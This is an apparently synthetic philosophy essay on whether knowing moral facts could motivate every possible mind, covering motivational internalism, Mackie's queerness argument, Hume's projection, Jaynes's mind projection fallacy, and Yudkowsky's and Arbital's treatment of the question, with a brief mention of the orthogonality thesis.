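# Can knowing a fact motivate every possible mind? Motivational internalism and the charge of projection

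## What is claimed, and the terms needed to state it

Motivational internalism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which someone who judges that she ought to do something, or who knows that it is good, necessarily feels some pull towards doing it. Motivational externalists, who hold the opposing view, agree that people usually feel such a pull but attribute it to whatever else those people want. Philosophers care about the dispute partly because some have used internalism to argue that moral judgments are not beliefs, or that there are no moral facts.

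The strongest form of motivational internalism holds that some facts, above all facts about what is right or good, motivate any mind that comes to know them, whatever else that mind is like. Critics call this projection. They argue that people feel moved by certain thoughts and then treat their own response as a feature of what they are thinking about.

Suppose Nora and Karl are about to light a pile of garden brush. Both know that hedgehogs are nesting in it, that the animals will burn alive, and that they could easily move the pile first in a minute. So both know that lighting it now would cause needless suffering. Nora feels some pull against doing it. Karl feels none, although he can describe what the hedgehogs will go through as accurately as she can. Karl might be a human being with an odd temperament, or he might have a mind unlike any human one. Internalists and externalists disagree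 about whether Karl, exactly as described, is possible and, if he is, what he is missing.

### Facts, judgments and pull

Moral facts, if there are any, include the fact that lighting the pile is wrong. This is different from the fact that the hedgehogs will suffer for nothing. Many people would say the suffering is what makes the act wrong, but someone could accept that the hedgehogs will suffer for nothing and never consider whether the act is wrong. Most of the literature is about people who accept the moral conclusion, so we will suppose that Karl also accepts that lighting the pile is wrong, or at least says he does.

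A moral judgment is the state of mind of someone who has reached a moral conclusion. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, use "judgment" for the mental state, not the sentence that expresses it, so someone can say "wrong" without judging anything to be wrong. Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, narrow the term further to judgments of the form "I ought to do this", setting aside judgments about other people's conduct. Merely wondering whether one ought to do something creates no expectation of motivation.

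In this debate, motivation means some pull, not necessarily a decisive one. Nora may light the pile anyway because it is getting dark, and she still counts as motivated to spare the hedgehogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers seem to agree, without exception, that moral motivation does not ordinarily override everything else. Requiring only some pull makes internalism harder to refute. If a critic describes a deeply depressed person who knows what she ought to do and does nothing, an internalist can answer that she has a pull too faint for her to notice.

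Three more terms name positions:

- Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists take them to be closer to desires or attitudes, so that to judge the fire wrong is already to be against it.
- Moral realism adds to cognitivism that some moral judgments are true, and that what makes them true does not depend on anyone's opinion of them.
- The Humean theory of motivation, which takes its name from David Hume, is the view that belief alone never motivates and that motivation always needs a separate desire. The belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection sends a patient to the pharmacy only if she thinks she has the infection and wants to be rid of it.

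### Where the necessity attaches

The philosopher Stephen Darwall coined the terms "judgment internalism" and "existence internalism" in 1983, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation*. Judgment internalism, which sets a condition on states of mind, is the thesis that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Existence internalism, which sets a condition on acts and states of affairs, is the thesis that nothing is good, right or a reason unless it, or awareness of it, can motivate.

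The two theses lead to different verdicts on the brush pile. If Karl is wholly unmoved, a judgment internalist will conclude that he has not really judged the act wrong, whatever he says. An existence internalist does not dispute Karl's sincerity, but holds that the act is wrong only if awareness of it could move someone to refrain.

Existence internalists also disagree about where the motivation comes from. J. L. Mackie, who argued that objective values would have to move whoever knew them, found in Plato the idea that the Good supplies the motive without help from the knower's desires. Bernard Williams instead tied a person's reasons to motives she already has. The Platonic view implies that Karl cannot have grasped the value at stake, while Williams's view allows that he may have no reason to spare the hedgehogs. The claim that some facts move every knower is closer to the Platonic view,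 but it doesn't require that the motive always prevail over other motives.

Most internalists have used "necessarily" to mean conceptual necessity. On this view, the meaning of "moral judgment" rules out an unmoved judge, just as the meaning of "bachelor" rules out a married bachelor. Metaphysical necessity depends on what a thing is, and people may have to discover it by investigation, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014) allow for both in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, and they suggest that some philosophers who deny that an unmoved judge is possible may be relying on an empirical view about what moral judgments do in human psychology. A merely psychological connection would be weaker still, a regularity in how human minds work. Jesse Prinz has defended internalism as a psychological thesis of this general kind, open to support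 from experiments.

How one argues depends on which of these claims is meant. If the claim is conceptual, a coherent story about Karl is enough to refute it, even if nobody like him has ever lived. If it describes a regularity of human psychology, only real people count against it, but because it covers only humans, it has no bearing on a Karl who is not human.

### Which minds the claim covers

The narrowest version covers only the speaker. It holds that when I call an act right, part of what I claim is that it motivates me. A wider version covers psychologically normal people. Faraci and McPherson explain "normal" in terms of a robust pattern in which judgment and motivation go together, rather than in terms of statistics. A case such as depression counts as a breakdown of that pattern. A third version, which Michael Smith made prominent in the 1990s, covers all rational agents. For this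 to be informative, "rational" must mean something other than "moved by one's own moral judgments", so Faraci and McPherson state it in terms of structural rationality, the coherence of a person's attitudes with one another. The widest version covers every possible mind.

| Who is covered | The claim, applied to the brush pile | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | Whoever sincerely calls the fire wrong is claiming, among other things, to feel a pull against it | A speaker who sincerely calls it wrong, adds that this leaves her cold, and does not contradict herself |
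| Normal humans | Any psychologically normal person who judges the fire wrong feels some pull against it | A psychologically normal person who judges it wrong and feels none |
| All rational agents | Any agent with coherent attitudes, human or not, who judges it wrong feels some pull | A coherent agent who judges it wrong and feels none |
| Every possible mind | Any mind at all that knows it is wrong feels some pull | One possible mind, however strange, that knows it is wrong and feels none |

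The rows are ordered by how widely each claim applies, but a wider claim does not always imply a narrower one. Normal people are often incoherent, so the claim about rational agents could be true while the claim about normal humans is false. If the thesis in the last row is only that *some* facts move every mind, Karl's indifference to hedgehogs does not refute it, because some other fact might still move him. To refute it, a critic needs either one mind that knows all the candidate facts and is moved by none, or, for each fact, a mind that knows it and is not moved by it.

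The claim about every possible mind had no settled name until *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, labelled it "universalist moral internalism". Arbital is an online reference site with much material on AI safety, and the thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The usual example is a highly intelligent machine that wants only more paperclips. If such a machine could also know what is right, it would be a counterexample to universalist internalism but not to the speaker version, since it need not call anything right. If the universalist claim had no separate name, a reader could easily suppose that the paperclip machine threatens everything philosophers have called internalism.

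Arbital adds that most modern philosophers who use the word do not mean the universalist claim, but roughly the speaker version. That description of their view is slightly inaccurate. The usual formulation sets a condition on making a moral judgment, and most who accept it do not think the judgment is partly *about* the judge's own motives. But the specialist literature supports Arbital's main point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most contemporary philosophers reject the idea of a motivating power that comes from moral properties, and stresses that moral realists need not believe that moral facts will move everyone regardless of their make-up.

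### Reasons, knowledge and belief

A fact can count in favour of an act without moving anyone to perform it. Philosophers call a consideration that counts in favour of an act a normative reason, and distinguish it from a motive, which is what moves someone to act. The hedgehogs' pain may be a normative reason for Karl to shift the pile even though he feels nothing. He may also have a strong urge to see the flames at once, and that urge may not be a normative reason.

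The word "internalism" is used for views about reasons as well as views about motivation, which makes the two easy to confuse. Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, treats the link between judgment and motivation and the link between reasons and a person's existing motives as separate debates. Björklund and colleagues also distinguish motivational internalism from moral rationalism, the view that whoever has a moral obligation has a reason to fulfil it. So someone who holds that needless suffering gives every possible mind a reason has not yet claimed that this reason would motivate every possible mind. She would need a further premise, for instance that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it. An opponent can use the same premise to argue that because nothing could bring Karl to care about hedgehogs, he has no reason to spare them.

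Knowing a moral fact also takes more than believing a moral claim, because only true claims can be known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has protested outside an abortion clinic and who, after long discussion, becomes convinced that abortion is permissible. Anyone would expect her to stop protesting. Her earlier and later judgments contradict each other, so at least one of them is false, yet her motivation followed both. In cases like hers, the truth of the judgment is not what motivates the person. Universalists can answer that mere belief motivates people sometimes and knowledge always does, but then the ordinary tie between judgment and motivation, which is the main evidence for judgment internalism, does little to support their claim.

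If no possible mind can judge an act wrong and stay unmoved, and if knowing that an act is wrong includes judging it wrong, then every possible mind that knows an act is wrong feels some pull. An unqualified judgment internalist may therefore seem to be a universalist already, but the two positions differ over Karl. A judgment internalist can accept that Karl has all the information Nora has, and deny only that his state of mind counts as moral judgment. That denial commits the judgment internalist to fairly little. If universalist internalism is to be more than a rule about words, its defenders have to say that Nora knows something Karl does not, and that he could not learn it and remain indifferent.

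### Three claims in tension

Much of the modern debate turns on three theses that many philosophers find attractive one at a time:

1. Moral judgments are beliefs (cognitivism).
2. Necessarily, whoever judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it (judgment internalism).
3. Belief alone never motivates, and a separate desire is always needed (the Humean theory).

If Nora's judgment is a belief, and beliefs motivate people only when combined with a separate desire, then someone could share her belief, lack the desire and not be motivated at all. Judgment internalism holds that such a person is impossible. These three claims can't all be true, so they are usually called the inconsistent triad.

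Non-cognitivists such as R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn reject the first thesis. They hold that Karl does not share Nora's judgment, because to share it he would have to be against the fire. Externalist realists such as Peter Railton, Richard Boyd and David Brink reject judgment internalism. They can say that Karl believes exactly what Nora believes but lacks a desire that most people have. John McDowell rejects the Humean theory and treats a failure to be moved as a failure to see the situation properly. Russ Shafer-Landau rejects both judgment internalism and the Humean theory. He argues that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, but that exhaustion or serious depression may stop them from doing so. Smith tries to keep all three theses by restricting judgment internalism to rational people.

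Calling the three theses inconsistent is slightly too strong, as Faraci and McPherson show. They could all be true if every possible judge had a desire to do what she ought, though it is hard to see why every possible judge would. They could also all be true because of how we sort beliefs. If we call any belief held on a Tuesday a "Tuesday belief", then necessarily all Tuesday beliefs occur on Tuesdays, and we need no psychological theory to explain why. Jon Tresan has proposed that "moral judgment" might similarly be a label we give to an ordinary belief only when motivation accompanies it. The necessity would then be real, but it would not show that the belief itself has any power to motivate.

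Universalist internalists have fewer options. They cannot give up cognitivism, because they hold that there is a fact to be known and that knowing it involves believing it. They also cannot treat the connection with motivation as a matter of labels, because they claim that the knowledge itself motivates. They must therefore reject the Humean theory, at least for some beliefs, or hold that every possible mind, including Karl's, already contains a desire that knowing the fact would engage.

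## Mackie's argument that objective values would have to move whoever knew them

Universalist internalists claim that some facts move any mind that knows them. The best-known modern description of such facts is J. L. Mackie's, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie argued that objective values, if they existed, would move anyone who knew them, and he took that as a reason to deny that they exist.

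### Plato's Forms

Mackie took his picture of an objective value from Plato's *Republic*. There, the Form of the Good is an eternal reality outside anyone's mind, and people can know it only after years of difficult study. The philosopher-kings who rule Plato's ideal city have completed that study. As Mackie reads him, Plato trusts them with unchecked power because anyone who knows the Form of the Good will pursue it, even against her other inclinations.

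Mackie distinguished an objective value from one that everybody happens to share. If every mind that ever existed wanted hedgehogs to be safe, he would call that agreement in valuing and still deny that their safety was an objective value. The explanation of why people pursue an objective good has to lie in the good itself, not in how they happen to be made.

R. M. Hare doubted that there was a real dispute about objective values. He asked his readers to imagine one world with objective values in its fabric and another in which those values have been annihilated, while the people in both go on caring about the same things. He could see no difference between the two. Mackie replied that the difference appears when somebody starts to care about something new. In the world with objective values, Karl could come to care about the hedgehogs merely by finding something out. In the other world,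 he would also have to develop a new sentiment. The question is then whether Karl could learn anything that would be enough, by itself, to make him care.

Mackie presented Plato's view as the main tradition of European moral philosophy and named Immanuel Kant and Henry Sidgwick as later members of it. His evidence for this is uneven, because of the three, only Plato held that knowing the good gives a person a motive that overrides all others. Mackie quotes Sidgwick as holding that what ought to be is the same for all minds and that the truths of ethics are also precepts, but a person can know a precept without following it. Kant believed that reason can move people to act without help from desire, though he did not claim to be able to explain how. This is a weaker claim than that reason always overrides desire.

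Even Plato's rulers are a doubtful example. Mizzoni, in *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie*, objects that they are finite and corruptible, and that absolute power might change how they act no matter what they know about the Forms. Plato also chooses them for their character and tests them for decades before they rule. If they govern well, it would be hard to tell whether their knowledge or their upbringing keeps them honest.

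### Hume's demand

In the early eighteenth century, the English philosopher Samuel Clarke argued that certain actions fit certain situations, and that reason can recognise this fitness much as it recognises relations between numbers. David Hume replied in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that knowing virtue is different from conforming one's will to it. He argued that if relations of fitness are supposed to oblige every rational mind, Clarke and his allies must both identify those relations and show that they are necessarily connected to the will, so that they influence every well-disposed mind, however much such minds differ in other ways.

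Hume thought nobody could meet this demand. He held that we learn what causes what only from experience, and in the introduction to the *Treatise* he applied this to the mind, arguing that we can discover its powers only by careful experiments. If he is right, nobody could establish by reflection alone that a moral relation will move minds unlike any we have met.

How easily a rationalist can meet the demand depends on what "well-disposed" means. If it means "disposed to do what is right", the demand is easy to meet, because Karl's indifference would exclude him. If it means something like "sane and attentive", Karl may well qualify, and the rationalist has to explain why Karl feels nothing.

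Mackie noticed a gap in Hume's case. A rationalist can agree that ordinary facts do not move people by themselves but reply that moral facts are the exception. Hume would then need a reason to rule out such exceptions. Mackie's reason was that facts of this kind would be too strange to believe in, and he called this the argument from queerness.

### The argument in steps

Mackie's own presentation runs to little more than three pages, and philosophers still disagree about how to reconstruct it. One version that stays close to his wording is:

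1. People who make moral claims purport to be talking about something objectively prescriptive, which directs people to act and does not depend on anyone's attitudes or practices.
2. Something objectively prescriptive would give anyone who knew it both a direction and an overriding motive.
3. Nothing gives everyone who knows it a direction and an overriding motive.
4. So positive moral claims are untrue.

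The conclusion covers only positive claims, such as "Lighting the brush pile is wrong." If it also covered negative claims, "Lighting the brush pile is not wrong" would be untrue too. "Untrue" here leaves open whether such claims are false or neither true nor false.

Mackie offered two considerations for the third step. Objectively prescriptive things would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and people would need a special faculty to detect them. Richard Joyce points out in *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that the second consideration depends on the first, because people would need a strange way of detecting values only if the values themselves were strange.

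The conclusion is the standard statement of error theory, but Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, argues that Mackie never drew it. According to Berker, Mackie thought that people are wrong to suppose that moral values are objective, but not that every positive moral claim is untrue. Berker counts forty-six places where Mackie gives his main thesis as the denial of objective values, fourteen where he denies objective moral values, and none where he simply says that there are no moral values. Mackie also spends the second half of his book defending a moral theory of his own. Gilbert Harman joked that this was like proving that God does not exist and then asking whether He is wise and loving, but on Berker's reading Mackie is not being inconsistent. Berker admits that one passage, in which Mackie considers saying that value statements cannot be true or false, fits his reading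 less well.

This dispute matters a good deal for what Mackie thought about morality but less for Karl's case, because on both readings Mackie denies that there is any fact that would move Karl whatever Karl is like.

### Must an objective value motivate everyone?

A moral realist can agree with Mackie that nothing gives everyone who knows it an overriding motive. She can still reject his conclusion, because she need not accept that moral facts would have to provide such a motive. Mizzoni calls Mackie's conception of objective value outdated and far-fetched. People often admit that they know what is right but that something else moves them more strongly, and he sees no reason to count this against the objectivity of what they know.

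Mizzoni's example counts against the word "overriding", but Mackie could drop that word without losing much. Suppose everyone who knew that lighting the pile is wrong, including Karl, felt only a faint pull against it, and Karl's pull didn't depend on what he wanted. The fact that lighting the pile is wrong would still be very different from the fact that the brush is dry. Mackie worries mostly about a motive that doesn't depend on the knower's make-up, and a faint motive of that kind is nearly as puzzling as a strong one.

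So a realist who shares the worry has to give up both the claim that the motive is strong and the claim that everyone who knows the fact has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how someone might grasp a moral fact without being moved by it, because of temporary irrationality, weakness of will, or a more permanent make-up that blocks the fact's influence. David Brink goes further and treats the whole connection between moral facts and motivation as contingent.

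A defender of Plato might answer that the people in these examples do not really *know* the moral fact. Mackie writes of "seeing" the Forms and of being acquainted with them, and Jonas Olson takes him to mean knowledge by acquaintance, which comes from encountering a thing rather than hearing about it. Hume remarks in the *Treatise* that nobody can form a just idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one. Perhaps Karl knows that lighting the pile is wrong only as someone who has never eaten a pineapple knows that it is sweet. This would protect the Platonic claim from most everyday counterexamples. But the claim that acquaintance always motivates can't be tested unless its defender has some way of telling whether Karl is acquainted with the wrongness other than by checking whether he is moved.

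In its motivational form, then, Mackie's argument threatens universalist internalism much more directly than it threatens realism. Mackie agrees with the universalist that moral facts would motivate anyone who knew them, but denies that there are any. A realist can reply that moral facts exist but need not motivate everyone who knows them.

### Motives or reasons

Some philosophers think Mackie's real target was something other than motivation. He illustrated objective prescriptivity with both Plato and Clarke, and Joyce observes that the two examples differ. Someone who knows Plato's Form of the Good cannot help being motivated, but Clarke's relations of fitness *demand* an action, and a person can recognise a demand and ignore it. If the hedgehogs' situation demands that Karl move the pile, he has a reason to move it whether or not he feels motivated to.

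Joyce and Richard Garner take Mackie to be concerned only with reasons, while Brink thinks he is concerned with motivation as well. Joyce and Garner can point to Mackie's 1982 claim that objective prescriptions would give people reasons that do not depend on their desires or purposes. But in his 1977 book Mackie mentions both a direction and an overriding motive, and adds that an objective good would make anyone who knew it pursue it. Brink's reading fits those words better. Joyce and Garner give Mackie a better argument, but it is probably not the only one he had in mind.

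Mackie did not reject every reason that is independent of the agent's desires. He thought it natural to say that a stranger's suffering gives a passer-by a reason to help, whatever the passer-by wants. But he held that human institutions are what make this way of talking legitimate. By "institutions" he meant practices with rules of conduct, including chess and promising, and he thought that nobody is logically committed to joining one. He did reject the idea of a reason that would bind Karl even if no such practice had ever existed.

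In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), Olson finds four arguments in Mackie, which concern how moral properties depend on natural ones, how people could know moral facts, how those facts would motivate, and what reasons they would give. He keeps only the argument about reasons, and the book contains its fullest recent defence. As Morton and Sampson (2014) explain in *Parsimony and the Argument from Queerness*, he drops the motivational argument because it relies on an implausibly strong internalism. The argument is supposed to refute moral non-naturalists, the realists who hold that moral facts are not part of the natural world that science studies. Few of them accept that internalism, so most can simply deny that moral facts guarantee motivation.

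It is harder for them to deny that moral facts give people reasons. Olson calls a reason reducible if it comes down to what would satisfy someone's desires or to the rules of some practice. A chess player has a reason not to move her rook diagonally, but the reason disappears if she stops playing or if the rules change. An irreducible reason does not come down to anything of this sort. If the hedgehogs' pain is an irreducible reason to move the pile, it counts in favour of moving it whatever Karl wants and whatever rules he accepts. Olson argues as follows:

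1. If there are moral facts, then some facts irreducibly favour certain ways of acting.
2. Irreducible favouring is queer.
3. If moral facts involve something queer, they are queer themselves.
4. So moral facts, if there are any, are queer.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that there are no moral facts. Mark Platts pointed out that neutrinos, aardvarks and impressionist paintings are queer too. Olson replies that these things stop seeming queer once we see how they fit into the natural order and help explain what we observe. He thinks moral facts explain nothing that we cannot explain without them. He suggests that moral thinking evolved because it helped people keep agreements and punish those who broke important rules, and that it would have done this whether or not there were moral facts.

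Critics have asked what the charge of queerness adds to this explanation. Morton and Sampson argue that being unlike everything else cannot be a reason to deny that something exists. The first physical object added to a world without any would be a fundamentally new kind of thing, yet nobody concludes that there are no physical objects. They think that Olson's argument has to rest on parsimony, the principle that we should not believe in more kinds of thing than we need, and that non-naturalists can answer that version too. Evers, in a review of *Moral Error Theory*, notes that Olson himself allows non-naturalists to deny that irreducible favouring is queer, and suspects that the queerness adds nothing to the argument. Townend, who defends the argument in a thesis, replies that a thing is queer if accepting it means adding a fundamentally new kind of property to our picture of the world,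 but agrees that the charge is not very persuasive until someone has explained moral thought without moral facts.

The same criticism applies to Mackie's claim about motivation. A fact that motivated every mind that knew it would be unlike other facts, but this does not show that no such fact exists. Mackie also needs to explain why people feel moved by moral thoughts if no such fact is moving them. His explanation was that people tend to objectify their attitudes.

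Olson's argument may also count against reasons for belief. Someone who has good evidence that it is raining seems to have a reason to believe so, whatever she wants and whatever rules she follows. If all irreducible reasons are suspect, this one is too, and then there may be no reason to believe error theory. Evers reports that Olson is prepared to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that claims about reasons for belief involve irreducible favouring. Olson answers that evidence is a fact that reliably indicates something else, so there can be evidence for error theory without any irreducible reasons to believe it. Someone who wants true beliefs will then have an ordinary reason, based on that desire, to follow the evidence.

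*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) argues that knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do. Suppose Nora knows that she ought to move the pile. There could also be a rival notion, "ought-twin", such that she ought-twin to light the pile at once. Both claims might be true, and Nora would still have to decide which notion to act on. A realist could answer that once Nora has asked what she *ought* to do, she has no further question to ask. But if the argument is right, even someone who knew every moral fact would still have to decide what to do, and this applies to Nora, who cares about the hedgehogs, as much as to Karl.

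Olson does not mention motivation in arguing against irreducible reasons, so even if universalists rebut that argument, they will not have thereby shown that moral facts move every mind.

### Korsgaard's reply

Objective prescriptions are hard to picture partly because, as Garner remarked, it is difficult to make sense of a demand that nobody makes. Mackie allowed that God, if he existed, could supply the prescriptive element by commanding people to live in a way that suited them. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who draws on Kant, looked for the source of such demands among ordinary creatures.

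Korsgaard agrees with Mackie that there are no objective values of Plato's kind, but she thinks some things in the world can provide both a direction and a motive. In a 1996 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says we are all familiar with beings that "tell us what to do and make us do it", by which she means people and the other animals. A child who cries out to be picked up is perhaps the simplest case, since she tells the adults nearby what to do and often gets them to do it.

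According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers find this idea elusive, even those who sympathise with Korsgaard's approach. The trouble is in the phrase "make us do it". Suppose the hedgehogs squeal as Nora and Karl bend down with the matches, and Nora stops. If the squealing made her stop by arousing her sympathy, it worked because of what she is like, and Karl, who has no such sympathy, will carry on. Mackie had asked for something that would move people whatever they were like. If Korsgaard means instead that the hedgehogs place Karl under an obligation, they may well give him a direction, but she still has to explain where his motive comes from.

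Korsgaard's explanation depends on a much larger theory about what anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing. Without that theory, her examples show only that people and animals often move those who already care about them, which Mackie never denied.

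## Whether the pull of moral facts is a human response read into the world

Anyone who agrees with Mackie that no fact moves every knower still has to explain why some people have thought otherwise. The usual explanation is projection. In the case of the brush pile, the argument goes like this:

1. When Nora thinks that lighting the pile is wrong, she feels a pull against lighting it.
2. The pull seems to her to come from the act and not from anything about herself.
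3. A mind with a different make-up could know everything Nora knows about the act and feel no pull.
4. So the pull depends on the mind as well as on the fact, and Nora is mistaken if she credits it to the fact alone.

Universalists deny the third step, which amounts to the claim that Karl is possible. To refute them, someone who accuses them of projection also needs an independent reason to think that Karl is possible, perhaps one drawn from the range of minds that could exist. But the first two steps help explain how universalism could look true even if it were false. If the pull Nora feels would seem to come from the act whether or not Karl shared it, then how it seems to her is very little evidence about Karl.

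### Hume's billiard balls and Mackie's objectification

Hume's most famous remark about projection concerns causes, not morals. In *Of knowledge and probability*, part of the *Treatise*, he asked where people get the idea that one billiard ball *must* move when another strikes it. In a single collision we see one ball arrive and the other leave, but we don't see that the second ball had to move. Watching a hundred more collisions changes nothing in the balls, but we come to expect the second movement as soon as we see the first. Hume concluded that the necessity is only this felt transition in our thought, and that we place it in the balls because the mind "has a great propensity to spread itself on external objects".

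Hume gave a similar account of morals in 1751. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, he observed that Euclid explained every property of the circle without mentioning its beauty. Hume took the beauty to be an effect that the figure has on minds of a certain kind, and he thought the same of the wrongness of crimes. When Nero killed his mother Agrippina, he knew who she was and all the other circumstances, so, like Karl, he was not short of information. According to Hume, we condemn Nero because we feel something he had hardened himself against, not because we have noticed a relation he missed.

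Hume then gave separate roles to reason and what he called taste, the capacity for moral and aesthetic feeling. We discover how things are through reason, but reason alone does not move us. Taste moves us by giving us pleasure and pain. It also produces "a new creation" by gilding or staining objects with colours borrowed from our feelings. On this account, the feeling that moves Nora also makes the act look wrong to her, which would explain why the wrongness itself seems to move her.

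Mackie called the process objectification, and Joyce (2010), in *Patterns of Objectification*, quotes his description of it as a "tendency to read our feelings into their objects". The description is not quite literal, because on Mackie's view people come to see a demand in the act rather than a feeling. Nobody thinks that the brush pile disapproves of being lit or, as Barry Stroud remarked, that a murder feels disgust. According to *Gripped by authority* (2018), the experience of moral judgment includes both an overriding authority and a grip on one's motives. But as with Clarke's relations of fitness, someone could think that the demand applies to Karl without expecting him to feel it.

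Joyce thinks Mackie's case against moral facts needs support from his claim of objectification. Some acts seem wrong to most people, and on a conservative view of evidence they may go on believing what seems true until they have a good enough reason to stop. Joyce thinks Mackie's better-known arguments, from queerness and from moral disagreement, leave the matter undecided. If Mackie could use objectification to explain why acts would seem wrong even if none were, the appearance would count for much less. But Joyce finds Mackie's arguments for objectification weak, so the case lacks the support it most needs.

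### Jaynes on probability

The physicist E. T. Jaynes came to a similar idea through probability theory. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), he criticised what he called the "mind projection fallacy". People commit it when they mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature, or when they are ignorant of something and conclude that nature itself is undecided. LessWrong's *Mind projection fallacy* gives the example of someone who tosses a coin and covers it with her hand. She can reasonably say that the probability of heads is 50 per cent, although the coin is already lying one way up, because the 50 per cent describes her information about the coin.

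Jaynes's own example takes more work. Suppose a Geiger counter clicks at random, at a known average rate, and that it clicks n₂ times in a period of length t₂. The probability that exactly n₁ of those clicks came in the first part of the period, of length t₁, is

p(n₁ | n₂) = C(n₂, n₁) × (t₁/t₂)^n₁ × (1 − t₁/t₂)^(n₂ − n₁)

where C(n₂, n₁) is the number of ways of choosing n₁ clicks out of n₂. If the counter clicked ten times in two hours, the probability that exactly five clicks came in the first hour is about 25 per cent. The average rate does not appear in the formula at all, so the answer is the same whether the counter usually clicks twice an hour or twenty times.

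This is odd if we think of probabilities as physical tendencies. The rate is the only thing in the example that influences the clicks, and later clicks do not cause earlier ones. Yet we should estimate the number of early clicks from the total, which includes the later ones, and ignore the rate. Jaynes concluded that the probability expresses what we can infer and need not correspond to any physical influence.

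Jaynes was not writing about ethics, although he did say in passing that ugliness and foolishness exist only in the eye of the observer. He also did not think that locating a property in the mind makes every judgment about it correct. According to *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, he held that any given state of partial information has only one correct set of starting probabilities. A moral philosopher might hope to copy this, and say that wrongness depends partly on the person judging but that some people still judge incorrectly. She would need an equivalent of Jaynes's rules of inference, though. Those rules are meant to fix what a person should *believe* on given information. It is much less clear what would fix what a person should care about, and that is where Nora and Karl differ.

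### One-place and two-place words

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, applied Jaynes's idea to attraction. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, he discusses old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. He suspects that the artists never asked whether aliens share human tastes, because they thought of the woman's attractiveness as a property of hers, like her height.

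Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the mistake out as a confusion between two functions in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*. The artist thinks of attractiveness as a function with one input:

Attractive(entity) = a number, zero or above

But the answer depends on who is looking, so the function needs two:

Attractive(admirer, entity) = a number, zero or above

On the second version, "attractive" is short for "attractive to M", and we have to say who M is. We can treat the pull of a moral fact the same way. Nora tends to think of pull as depending only on the fact, Pull(fact), when she should think of it as depending on the mind too, Pull(mind, fact). If W is the fact that lighting the pile is wrong, Pull(Nora, W) is above zero, and Pull(Karl, W) is zero if Karl is possible.

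The notation makes the dispute clearer but doesn't settle it. A universalist can accept the two-place version and still say that, for some fact F, Pull(M, F) is above zero for every mind M that knows F. To deny this, Yudkowsky needs his separate claim, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, that whether an argument compels a mind depends on how that mind works.

Yudkowsky also describes a second way to understand "attractive", which matters more for moral realism. We can fix the function's first input, the admirer, and keep the function that remains, which programmers call currying. For example, if we fix the first number as 2 in a function that adds two numbers, we get a function that adds 2 to any number. If we fix the admirer as Fred, the artist, we get a one-place function that scores women by their curves, skin, clothes and so on, without referring to Fred. In Yudkowsky's example,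 the woman scores 5 on Fred's function and 0.01 on the alien's, while a slime mould scores 3 on the alien's. Fred and the alien can agree on all three scores and still pursue different things.

Perhaps "wrong" works like this too, and names a fixed standard that Nora happens to use. Karl could then apply Nora's standard to the brush pile, correctly conclude that lighting it is wrong, and not care, much as the alien could work out Fred's scores without being attracted to anyone. The act would be wrong whatever Karl felt about it. But suppose Karl came from a people who used the word "wrong" for some other standard. On this view, he would not be contradicting Nora when he said that burning hedgehogs is not wrong, though most of us would think that they disagree.

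### Arbital's diagnosis

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* applies the charge of projection to universalist internalism. Many people feel that certain acts are compellingly right. According to the article, universalists expect the world to contain a basic property of rightness that matches this feeling, so that any sufficiently powerful mind that knew about the property would have to act accordingly. The article calls this "an overly direct correspondence" between the feeling and the world. Our sense of rightness might instead track something that is not compelling in itself, such as the result of a complicated calculation about which outcomes are better, in which case the compulsion would come from us.

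A universalist can reply that feelings and perceptions sometimes match the world quite directly, as when a plate looks round and is round. Arbital's objection therefore needs some reason to think that a match is less likely for rightness than for roundness, beyond the claim that universalists expect a close match. One reason is that roundness explains other things besides our seeing it, such as why round things roll. It is much more doubtful that the compelling quality of rightness explains anything apart from our feeling compelled.

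Arbital also denies that people want an irreducible moral property before they hear the theory. A hunter-gatherer who has never argued about the nature of morality has no settled view on whether her feeling of rightness must correspond to such a property. Mackie, by contrast, located the mistake in ordinary moral judgment itself. If Arbital is right, the mistake lies in a philosophical theory that many people find attractive once they hear it, and someone could give up the theory without changing her mind about any particular act.

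### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Suppose Jane sees two youths hurting a cat. She disapproves, and her disapproval leads her to experience what they are doing as impermissible. Joyce's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this example and treats projectivism as an account of what causes moral experience. This account alone does not imply that Jane is wrong. "Impermissible" might mean something like "apt to arouse disapproval in people like Jane". Hurting the cat would then be impermissible, and Jane's belief would be true even though her feelings produced it.

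We need two more premises to show that Jane is mistaken. The first is that her belief attributes something to the act beyond its power to arouse a response in people like her. The second is that nothing of that kind exists in the world. Joyce separates these questions in *Is Moral Projectivism Empirically Tractable?* "Minimal" projectivism holds only that we experience morality as objective and that this experience originates in an affective attitude, such as an emotion. The "nihilistic" version adds that the experience is mistaken.

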